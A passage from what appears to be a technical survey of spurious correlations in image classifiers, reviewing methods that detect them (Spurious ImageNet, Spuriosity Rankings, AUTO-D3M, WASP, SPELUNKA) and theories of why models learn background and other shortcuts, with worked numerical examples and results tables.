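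This method relies on human judgement for the bounding box and treats everything inside it as legitimate. It would therefore miss a model that guesses hair colour from a person's face if the box surrounds the whole person. It could also miss a model's reliance on a large background. If water fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, so the model's confidence may hardly change even if the model relies entirely on the water.

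Dammu and Shah try to find these correlations without using boxes. For each class, they train a small second model to predict when the main classifier will be wrong, and they make a heatmap of the features that the second model uses. They flag an image if this heatmap differs enough from the classifier's ordinary one. Their examples include a classifier that recognised racquets by the tennis court and trains by the railway tracks. The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of each test set, but Dammu and Shah left it to later work to measure how many of these flags a person would confirm, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

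### Features inside the network

Just before it gives an answer, an image classifier has turned the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, search these features for groups of training images that reach their class score in an unusual way:

1. Take a classifier that has been trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Theirs has 2,048 features.
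2. For every training image of one class, multiply each feature by its weight for that class. The products and a constant add up to the class score.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the products vary most from image to image. The class score of an image x is then a constant plus the contributions α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on of these components.
4. For each of the first 128 components, start with a plain grey image and alter it slightly so that the component contributes as much as possible. Keep the ten components whose altered images the classifier assigns to the class most confidently.
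5. Show a person each altered image, the five training images with the highest contribution, and heatmaps for all six. The person marks the component as spurious if the altered image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoid the class object.

For example, suppose only two products matter for the class "hummingbird". The product for the bird is always 5, and the product for a bird feeder is 3 in the 15% of images with a feeder and 0 in the others. The average score is then 5.45, and the score varies only because of the feeder. The first component therefore adds 2.55 to the score of an image with a feeder and subtracts 0.45 from the score of an image without one.

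However, if every hummingbird image had a feeder, the product for the feeder would not vary and would become part of the constant, so the method would miss the correlation.

A machine learning researcher labeled the components first, taking about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed the ones on which the two disagreed, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

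Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed the spurious feature without the class object. They sorted the nine million photographs in Open Images by a component's contribution and kept those that four classifiers all assigned to the class. Where Open Images had too few, they added some from Flickr. The classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labeled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers had used only one of the four classifiers to find the features, so the problem probably comes from the training images.

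Worst-group accuracy would not reveal most of these errors. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so an image of an empty feeder does not belong to any group in its test set. The exceptions are errors caused by a feature that two classes share. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifiers mistake some fountains for fireboats.

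### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign it to the class. For each feature, the AUC measures how well a model's predicted probability for the class separates these photographs from real test images of the class. The model's score is the average AUC over the 100 features. A model that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1.

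| Model | Trained on | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50, used to find the features | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | LAION-2B, a large web collection | 0.912 |
| BEiT-L/16 | A larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.921 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The scores somewhat exaggerate the problem because the test set includes only photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers. This selection most disadvantages the robust ResNet50, which was one of the four; the spurious features were also taken from it.

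Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether the components cause the errors. They removed the spurious components' positive contributions to the robust ResNet50's class scores, without retraining the model. Its mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The components therefore account for a good part of the model's reliance on these features, but not all of it.

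### Ranking images by their spurious features

*Spuriosity Rankings* finds spurious correlations using single features of a robust network instead of combinations of features. For each ImageNet class, people examined the five features that contributed most to the class score and decided whether each one responded to part of the object. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. The decision depends on the class, so a feature that responds to flowers is legitimate for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

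The method then gives each image a spuriosity score, which measures how strongly the spurious features of its class respond to it:

spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious features i of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here r_i(x) is the response of feature i to image x, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of its responses within the class. Sorting a class by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other, which makes a minority cell visible even though nobody recorded the background.

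All 89 models in the study were roughly 10% to 30% less accurate on the images with low scores. The gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and the same classes tended to have large gaps in every model. This again suggests that the gaps come mainly from the training images. In a few classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious feature was present. Many of the images responsible had wrong labels or showed several objects.

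The same procedure also found correlations in smaller datasets. On Waterbirds, it found features that respond only to the background. On CelebA's hair-colour task, which researchers normally use to study correlations with sex, the images at the two ends of the ranking differed in skin colour. A model might therefore associate brown skin with brown hair and do badly on blond people with brown skin, but this was inferred from looking at the images, without measuring a difference in accuracy.

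Neuhaus and colleagues found fewer spurious features than *Spuriosity Rankings*, partly because they counted only features that can trigger a class without the object. But they found some that the single features missed. For hummingbirds, the five most important single features all picked out similar images, and none revealed the feeder. Principal components have to point in different directions, so they pick out more varied groups of images.

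Different models do worst on the two tests. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, robust models have the smallest gaps, and models based on CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, have the largest. On Spurious ImageNet, the robust ResNet50 does very badly and the CLIP model does well. The selection of photographs explains part of this. The tests also measure different errors, and a model may avoid one but make the other. *Spuriosity Rankings* measures whether a model overlooks an otter when the water is missing, and Spurious ImageNet measures whether it sees a hummingbird when there is only a feeder.

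Both methods rely on people to recognise what a feature shows. This works for feeders and graffiti but would probably fail for traces of a scanner or of resizing, since a person could look at five X-rays from the same machine and see nothing in common. Teotia, Mao and Vondrick (2022), in *Finding Spuriously Correlated Visual Attributes*, make the features easier to interpret by converting them into named visual attributes before measuring their correlation with each class. But a person still has to decide which attributes are spurious.

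### Mistakes

If a model has learned a shortcut, its mistakes should be concentrated in the minority cells. A simple way to find these cells is to train a model and group the images it misclassifies. Just Train Twice does this with a deliberately weak first model, then trains a second model with more weight on the misclassified images. If the first model used only the background in Waterbirds, it would misclassify exactly the 240 images in the minority cells.

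The first model has to be weak because a stronger one can memorise the exceptions. Seven of Delzer and Bender's nine models classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority cells, so there were no training mistakes to search. Yet their worst-group accuracy on new images was between 1% and 42%. Mistakes on separate validation images would have been more informative, but each minority cell had only two such images.

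Mistakes also have other causes, such as wrong labels, blurred images and hard-to-recognise objects. Slice discovery tries to separate these causes by looking for sets of misclassified images that have something in common. Domino (2022) looks for groups of images on which a model does badly and describes them using a shared representation of images and text. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach called Distill, which finds the direction that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones, then searches a list of phrases for those that point the same way.

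All these methods need counterexamples. If feeders appear in every hummingbird image in the validation set and in no other images, a model that relies on feeders makes no mistakes that could reveal it. The methods can also find only groups on which the model does badly, so they don't detect when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Which training images does a prediction depend on?

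Jain and colleagues use a different signal to find hidden groups. They assume that a model's predictions for such a group depend on different training images from its predictions for the rest of the class. Their method, AUTO-D3M, works on one class at a time:

1. For each validation image z, estimate a list of numbers τ(z), with one number for every training image. The number shows how much including that training image raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for z.
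2. Stack these lists into a table, with one row for each validation image.
3. Find the first principal component of the table, which is the direction in which the rows differ most.
4. Divide the validation images into two groups according to their position along this direction.

For example, when the model classifies a waterbird on land, training on other waterbirds on land should raise its confidence in the right answer, while training on landbirds on land should lower it. Predictions for waterbirds on water should depend on different training images, so the two kinds of waterbird should end up at opposite ends.

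To test the groups, Jain and colleagues removed the training images that most harmed the worse-performing groups, then trained a new model. If the groups were meaningless, this should not much improve accuracy on the worst of the true cells.

| Task | Ordinary training | Groups found by AUTO-D3M | True groups known for the validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
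| CelebA, blond or not | 45.9% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, old or young | 56.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% |

The groups that AUTO-D3M found were nearly as useful as the true ones, which is strong evidence that they were related to the real attributes. But each of these datasets has one dominant spurious correlation, and the first principal component may not be enough when there are several. The method also cannot show that a dataset has no spurious correlation. It would still produce two groups, because Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that the worse-performing group always contained 35% of the validation images in the class.

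AUTO-D3M produces groups without attribute names, so a person has to look at the groups and work out how they differ. It also takes a lot of compute, because estimating τ(z) normally requires training about 100 models, each on half of the data.

### Captions and word embeddings

Image captions can help name the attribute, which the other methods leave unnamed. Bias-to-Text, for example, looks for words that are unusually common in the captions of misclassified images. If "forest" often appears in the captions of misclassified waterbirds, the forest background may be causing the errors. Because the method relies on misclassified images, it too needs counterexamples to the correlation.

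Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, look for the words in the weights of the classifier instead. They use CLIP, which represents images and text as points in the same space, so that a photograph of a forest lies close to the word "forest":

1. Give each class a set of weights equal to CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "landbird".
2. Train these weights on the labelled images. They drift away from the class name towards whatever helps to predict the label.
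3. Have another model write captions for the training images, and extract the most important phrases from them.
4. Use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove phrases that name a class or a member of one.
5. For each class, compare the trained weights with every remaining phrase c, and rank the phrases by how much closer they are to this class than to the class they resemble least:

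score(k, c) = w_k · c − min over all classes j of (w_j · c)

6. Keep the phrases at the top of the ranking, before the scores level off.

If the phrase "forest" has a similarity of 0.30 with the trained weights for landbirds and 0.10 with those for waterbirds, it scores 0.20 for landbirds and 0 for waterbirds. A phrase equally similar to both classes scores 0 for both, even if the similarity is high.

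On ImageNet, the method found that the weights for "fire truck" had moved towards firefighters. Păduraru and colleagues then presented a photograph that clearly showed a peafowl, another ImageNet class, and no fire truck, yet the model classified it as a fire truck. An error-based method would have needed such a picture in advance to detect the correlation, whereas this method suggested what kind of picture to look for.

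Păduraru and colleagues compared lists of phrases by adding them to the descriptions that the original CLIP model uses to classify images without further training, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". On Waterbirds, their own phrases raised worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3%, while phrases from Bias-to-Text raised it to 48.1%. On CelebA, the difference was negligible, with 73.1% for their phrases and 72.8% for those from Bias-to-Text or for none. Another method, which uses attributes proposed by a language model, lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 50.6%. The test is indirect, because a phrase can make a description more accurate without being the shortcut that a trained model uses.

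The method runs without a person, but it now relies on the filter in step 4 to separate legitimate features from spurious ones. The filter removes bird names, for example, but could let "webbed feet" through because the phrase isn't a bird name. The method would then rank webbed feet as a spurious correlation for waterbirds, although they are a good reason to call something a waterbird.

Methods based on captions also miss any attribute that the captioning model doesn't mention. The ISIC 2019 audit ranked the year of collection and the original image size as the greatest risks in that dataset, and a caption of a skin lesion is unlikely to mention either. These methods therefore complement the audits and the checks of brightness and blur, but cannot replace them.

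### Associations in vision-language models

Models that connect images and text have no fixed set of classes, so there is often no list of mistakes to start from. SPELUNKA, the method that Parent and colleagues propose, looks instead at which images a model ranks highest for a word:

1. Collect images of one kind, such as faces, and have a captioning model describe each one.
2. Have a language model extract the objects and descriptions from the captions, and merge those that mean the same thing.
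3. Rank the images by how well the model under test thinks they match a query, such as "person", and take those at the top.
4. For each description, subtract its share among all the images from its share among the top images.
5. Repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images, and keep only differences that are clearly above or below zero.

In 2026, Parent and colleagues tested three CLIP models and two newer models, AIMv2 and SigLIP. The table shows some of the differences, in percentage points, for the query "person" on two face datasets, FairFace and UTKFace.

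| Model | Description | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 | Asian woman | +18.7 | +16.8 |
| AIMv2 | Asian man | +16.9 | +11.9 |
| AIMv2 | Smiling | +12.3 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP | Smiling woman | +7.7 | +15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Asian man | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Smiling | −8.7 | +2.0 |

Every image shows a person, so an unbiased ranking should not depend on whether that person is Asian or smiling. Of the 15 differences that Parent and colleagues could compare across the two collections, 14 had the same direction in both. The associations therefore seem to come from the models rather than from one set of photographs, although some nearly vanished in the second collection. They also vary by model, so smiling may raise an image's rank with AIMv2 but not with CLIP.

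The captioning model can make mistakes too. Parent and colleagues prove that this does not change the direction of a difference as long as the captions mention a feature more often when it is present than when it is absent. If α is the chance that a caption mentions a feature that is there, and β the chance that it mentions one that is not, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

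With α = 0.60 and β = 0.05, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 11 points.

But the proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top images as for the others. Suppose half of the people are smiling in both sets, but the captions mention 60% of the smiles overall and 80% of those in the top images, perhaps because these faces are clearer. Smiling would then wrongly appear to be 10 points more common in the top images. Parent and colleagues obtained similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring, but all three might describe clear faces more fully.

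They also compared SPELUNKA with versions of Domino and Distill they had adapted to rankings. For each method, they used 16 of the attributes or groups it had found to predict whether an image would be in the top 5% for a query. Distill needs sub-labels, such as types of jewellery, so it could not run on every dataset.

| Images and query | Domino | Distill | SPELUNKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion products, "jewelry" | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
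| Emotional scenes, "person" | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Household photographs, "TV" | 0.82 | – | 0.92 |
| FairFace, "face" | 0.72 | – | 0.97 |

SPELUNKA's average AUC over all the queries was 0.93. With two attributes instead of 16, its AUC on "jewelry" fell to 0.56, below both Domino and Distill. These AUCs measure how well each method predicts a model's ranking, not how well it finds spurious correlations. If a model ranks rings above bracelets for "jewelry", then "ring" helps to predict its ranking, even though the model may only be treating rings as more typical. Parent and colleagues leave it to a person to judge which associations are harmful or out of place.

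## Why does the correlation make a classifier less accurate for some subgroups?

A correlation between class and attribute can produce unequal accuracy even if the classifier never uses the attribute. Some classes are harder to recognise than others, and the classifier will make more mistakes on a subgroup with more images of the hard class. The classifier may also use the attribute as a shortcut for predicting the class, which causes errors in the minority cells, the combinations of class and attribute with few images.

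### A gap without a shortcut

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 70% of malignant skin lesions and 95% of benign ones in both older and younger patients. Half of the older patients' lesions are malignant, and a tenth of the younger patients' are. The classifier is right on 82.5% of the older patients' lesions (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 92.5% of the younger patients' (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95). Its accuracy is 10 percentage points lower for older patients because more of their lesions are malignant, and it identifies malignant lesions less reliably than benign ones.

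In general, let p be the share of positive images in a subgroup, TPR the true positive rate (the share of positive images that the classifier gets right) and TNR the true negative rate. Then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR = TNR + p × (TPR − TNR)

If TPR and TNR are the same in two subgroups, subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

accuracy gap = |p₁ − p₀| × |TPR − TNR|

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

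Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, prove this as a theorem. They measure the correlation in the other direction, as the difference between the shares of positive and negative images that belong to the subgroup, so their formula has an extra factor:

accuracy gap = [P(Y=1) × P(Y=0)] / [P(Z=1) × P(Z=0)] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|

Y is the class, Z is the subgroup, and π₁ and π₀ are those two shares. The theorem assumes that once the class is known, the image contains no further information about the subgroup, which means a model cannot use the attribute as a shortcut. The theorem therefore covers only the effect of the class mix, although Liang and colleagues present it as an explanation of how spurious correlations widen accuracy gaps.

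The class mix can also raise the overall accuracy of the subgroup that contains the smallest minority cell. Suppose a hair-colour classifier recognises 80% of blond people and 98% of everyone else, regardless of sex. With the class shares in CelebA, it would be right on about 94% of women and 98% of men, because far more of the women are blond. Someone who compared only these two overall figures would conclude that the model works worse for women, and would not learn how accurate it is for blond men.

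Comparing accuracy on images of the same class removes the effect of the class mix. If the class mix alone causes the accuracy gap, the classifier is as accurate on waterbirds on land as on waterbirds on water. A difference between those two subgroups must have another cause, such as reliance on a shortcut or harder images in one subgroup.

### How far does the background alone get?

A rule that classifies by background alone gets 95% of the Waterbirds training images right and every image in the minority cells wrong. A model that follows this rule could gain at most five percentage points of accuracy by learning to recognise birds.

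Once a model has learned to use the background, training gives it little push to learn what the birds look like. Networks usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct class. Each image pushes the model's score towards the right answer with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong class. A model that starts by giving both classes 50% receives a total push of about 2,398 from the 4,795 images. Once it has learned only how common waterbirds are on each background, the total is 424, and the average loss has fallen from 1 bit to 0.24 bits.

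The 240 images in the minority cells contribute half of the remaining gradient, so they still affect training. But a model can reduce the loss on those images without learning what a waterbird looks like, for example by memorising each image.

This does not yet explain why a network would start with the background, since the bird is a better guide to the label. A model that recognised birds perfectly would make no errors. Real networks also use the bird to some extent. In the original Waterbirds study, ordinarily trained networks correctly classified 60% of the images in their worst cell, where a classifier using only the background would get every image wrong.

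### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it points to the right label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which they could change each property on its own:

1. Draw two numbers for each example, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability.
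2. Multiply each number by a scale factor and spread it over 100 input values. A larger factor makes the feature more available.
3. Train a network on 3,200 examples and measure how much more it relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

When the shortcut and the intended feature each predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was much larger, they relied on it even if it was less predictive than the intended feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger-scale feature. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create one.

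Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off. In a simplified model of a wide two-layer network, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The output is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The proof relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold probably does not carry over to real networks.

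In images, a feature's size seems to have the same effect as scale. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. A ResNet18 network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason they so often become shortcuts.

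They then tested this on images sampled from Waterbirds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on these images. Because these changes did not alter the labels, this is good evidence that how easily a network can extract the background affects how much it uses it.

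This also fits the results of Delzer and Bender, whose networks relied more on background brightness and watermarks than on a person's sex.

### Why small weights favour simple features

Many researchers explain shortcuts by classifiers' tendency to rely on simple features, but they define "simple" in different ways. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as simple if it varies a lot across the training set, which can be calculated. The paper studies linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features of an existing network.

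A linear classifier with enough features can usually fit its training images in many ways. If it trains for long enough, standard training leads towards the solution with the smallest weights, called the max-margin classifier:

minimise ‖w‖² such that yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here xᵢ is the list of features, yᵢ is the label, coded as 1 or −1, and w is the list of weights. The condition requires a score of at least 1 for every example labeled 1 and at most −1 for every example labeled −1.

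A feature with large values needs only a small weight. Suppose the background feature is 5 or −5 and the bird feature is 1 or −1. A score of 1 requires a weight of 0.2 on the background, which adds 0.04 to ‖w‖², or a weight of 1 on the bird, which adds 1. The background gives the wrong answer for the minority cells, so the classifier also needs other weights to correct those images. If these corrections add little to ‖w‖², the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² relies heavily on the background.

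Holstege and colleagues simulated such a case with 1,000 examples. The intended feature separated the classes almost perfectly, while the spurious feature had five times its scale but matched the label only 90% of the time. The remaining features were noise. With enough noise features, ordinary training relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to fit the examples where that feature didn't match the label. The researchers then whitened the data, rescaling it so that it varied equally in every direction. Accuracy in the worst cell became nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and was still much better than without whitening when there were more. Whitening uses no information about the attribute, so the difference in scale must have caused much of the problem.

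This seems to conflict with the finding that linear models have little bias towards available features. The likely explanation is that Hermann and colleagues' linear models had no noise features that could be used to fit the exceptions. Some training errors were therefore unavoidable, and relying on the weaker feature would have lowered training accuracy.

### When the intended feature is perfect

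A model's use of a spurious feature is easiest to explain when the intended feature is unreliable or hard to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use a spurious feature even when the intended feature is reliable and easy to learn. They studied tasks in which the intended feature completely determines the label and a linear classifier can use it. The spurious feature in these tasks has only two values and is unrelated to the intended feature within each class.

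In the simplest such task, a max-margin classifier ignores the background. If the bird and the background are each coded as 1 or −1, a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background gives every image a score of 1 for its correct label. Adding a background weight of 0.2 would raise the scores in the majority cells to 1.2 but lower those in the minority cells to 0.8, so the bird would need a larger weight to bring them back to 1. Both weights would then be larger, however rare the minority cells are, whereas a max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every image a score of at least 1.

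In real images, however, some birds are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit a set of images grow with the number of images, probably because a larger set contains more hard ones. A classifier that uses only the bird must fit the hard images in all four cells. One that also uses the background can use it to help fit the majority cells and has to rely on the bird alone only for the few images in the minority cells, so it needs smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew.

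Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority cells from the intended feature alone, divided by the size of the weights needed to fit all the images that way. With a spurious feature of 1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ weight ≤ 1/r − 1

A stronger correlation leaves fewer images in the minority cells, which lowers r. If r is 0.04, the weight on the background is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, so an image with a score of 1 is misclassified. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and reversing the background rarely changes the prediction.

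The other skew, which Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical, comes from stopping training after a limited time. In the two-feature task, the first training step changes the weights on the bird and the background in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, where p is the share of images in the majority cells. For p = 0.95, 2p − 1 is 0.90, so the classifier at first relies on the background almost as much as on the bird. Later steps reduce the background's influence relative to the bird's, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The influence that remains at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000.

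One experiment tested the statistical skew by itself. Its training set contained two copies of every image, one in which a spurious feature matched the label and one in which it did not. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no hard images, so the geometric skew stayed at zero. Networks trained on the skewed set still relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

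Nagarajan and colleagues studied linear classifiers on easy tasks and found that they did not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew was present. They expect other causes in harder tasks and in deep networks, so the two skews are not a complete list.

### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network larger can lower its accuracy in the worst cell, even though larger networks usually have better average accuracy.

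Most of their experiments departed from ordinary training by giving each cell the same total weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. They varied the width of a ResNet10 network on CelebA. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a pretrained network's features and varied the number of combinations.

| Error in the worst cell of the test set | CelebA | Waterbirds |
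|---|---|---|
| Best small model, cells weighted equally | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large models, cells weighted equally | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary training, any size | Over 50% | About 44% |

The small models misclassified some of their training images. The large ones made no training errors, even in the minority cells, but did badly on new images from those cells. They had memorised the minority training images, fitting each one by details that did not help with other images.

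Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. In one of their simulations, 300 of 3,000 examples were in the minority cells. The spurious feature had almost no noise, so a model using it had to memorise only those 300. The intended feature was noisier and pointed to the wrong label for about 16% of all examples, so a model using it would have had to memorise around 480. Large models used the spurious feature and had an error of about 55% in the worst cell, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers made the cells equal in size or made the spurious feature uninformative, large models did better than small ones.

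By the same count, a model that uses the background in Waterbirds must memorise 240 images, which are 5% of the training set. Using the bird would require less memorisation only if predicting from the bird gave the wrong label for fewer than 5% of the images.

The effect can be derived for a linear classifier with one intended feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of noise features. Each training example has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can memorise an example by giving weight to its pattern, with almost no effect on other examples. Each memorised example adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared norm of the weights, ‖w‖². If the classifier uses the spurious feature, ‖w‖² grows with the number of minority examples, while if it uses only the intended feature, ‖w‖² grows with the size of the whole dataset. The max-margin classifier has the smallest ‖w‖² that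 separates the training data with a fixed margin, so it uses the spurious feature when the minority is small enough.

The theorem states that the error in the worst cell is then at least two thirds, provided that:

- at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in the majority cells, and there are at least 100 minority examples
- the variance of the intended feature within each class is at least 1, when the class averages are 1 and −1
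- the spurious feature has almost no noise
- the overall size of the noise patterns is below a limit that depends on the number of majority examples
- N is sufficiently large

Without any noise features, and with the cells weighted equally, the error in the worst cell can be below one quarter under similar conditions.

These conditions are extreme. The first two numbers imply a dataset of at least 200,100 examples with a minority of 0.05%, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, and the simulations suggest that it also works with a much larger minority. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the intended feature might be accurate but complicated instead of noisy.

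The best evidence that memorisation matters in real images comes from removing data. Discarding images until all four cells of CelebA were equally large left only 3.4% of the training set. The error of a large model in the worst cell fell to 15.1%, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. With fewer majority images in the training set, a model that uses the intended feature has fewer of them to memorise. Giving the minority more weight does not change that number, which explains why it failed for large models.

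*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looked for memorisation in ordinarily trained networks. A small set of neurons strongly affected training accuracy in the minority cells but hardly affected it in the majority cells. The drop in accuracy from training to test images was also much larger in the minority cells than in the majority cells, as one would expect if the networks had memorised the minority training images.

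### Is a larger model worse?

Under ordinary training, using a larger network does not seem to reduce accuracy in the cell with the lowest accuracy. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several network types without weighting the cells. Among networks pretrained on other images, larger ones did better in the worst cell of Waterbirds, where ResNet152 had about 18% less error than ResNet18. Size made no clear difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch. This does not contradict the earlier result, because ordinary training had already produced poor accuracy in the worst cell at every size.

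In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally have higher worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where the model does worst, but only if the classes are suitably balanced during training. On CelebA, balancing the classes by showing the model images of blond people more often made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on. They attribute this to overfitting, because the model sees the same few blond men again and again. Discarding images of non-blond people worked better. On Waterbirds, however, discarding images of landbirds hurt worst-group accuracy because it cut the number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

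Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Earlier studies had each examined one or two suspected causes, so they varied several in datasets generated from the same causal graph. The graph has two binary variables, A and B, with A influencing B and both influencing the input (A → B, A → X ← B). The task is to predict A, and the possible shortcut is to use B. They mixed ordinary examples with ones in which they set B independently of A, then measured how much accuracy fell when B no longer depended on A. They trained small networks of different depths and widths on three kinds of task:

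- In the easy task, the examples form four separate circles, and a straight line separates the two values of A. Ordinary training was robust until only about 1% of the examples had an independent B.
- In the difficult task, the boundary for A is a complicated curve and the boundary for B is simpler. Accuracy fell more as the curve became more complicated, and less in larger networks.
- In the impossible task, the circles overlap, so no rule based on the intended feature is always right. Here larger networks relied more on the shortcut, especially when few examples had an independent B.

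In the difficult and impossible tasks, more examples with an independent B made the networks more robust.

The effect of network size therefore depends on why the intended feature is hard to use. A larger network can learn a complicated feature, but if the feature is noisy, as in the theory of Sagawa and colleagues, it can use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. This might also explain why larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, since a bird has a definite species but the line between blond and brown hair is vague. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiments used artificial inputs with only two dimensions. The robustness on easy tasks also suggests that the skews described by Nagarajan and colleagues may have little effect in small networks until the correlation is nearly perfect.

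### Large pretrained models

A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has already learned many features before it sees the correlated dataset. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. They did not train the models on the test tasks, so the models could not have memorised the examples in the minority cells, and any shortcuts had to come from the web data.

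Models with more parameters tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with a rank correlation of 0.48. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car, the rank correlation was only 0.05. Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On CelebA, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons and averaged 0.6 percentage points lower across all 26. On UrbanCars, it averaged 4.2 points lower, but it did better about as often as it did worse.

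The amount of training data was a more consistent predictor, with rank correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The two groups of models also differed in design, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing this difference to filtering alone.

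Further training on a correlated dataset can help or harm such a model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trained a CLIP model on two versions of Waterbirds, one with the usual 95% correlation and one with no minority images. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell.

| Training on Waterbirds | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 57.1% | 31.3% |
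| Linear classifier, then the whole network | 73.9% | 18.7% |

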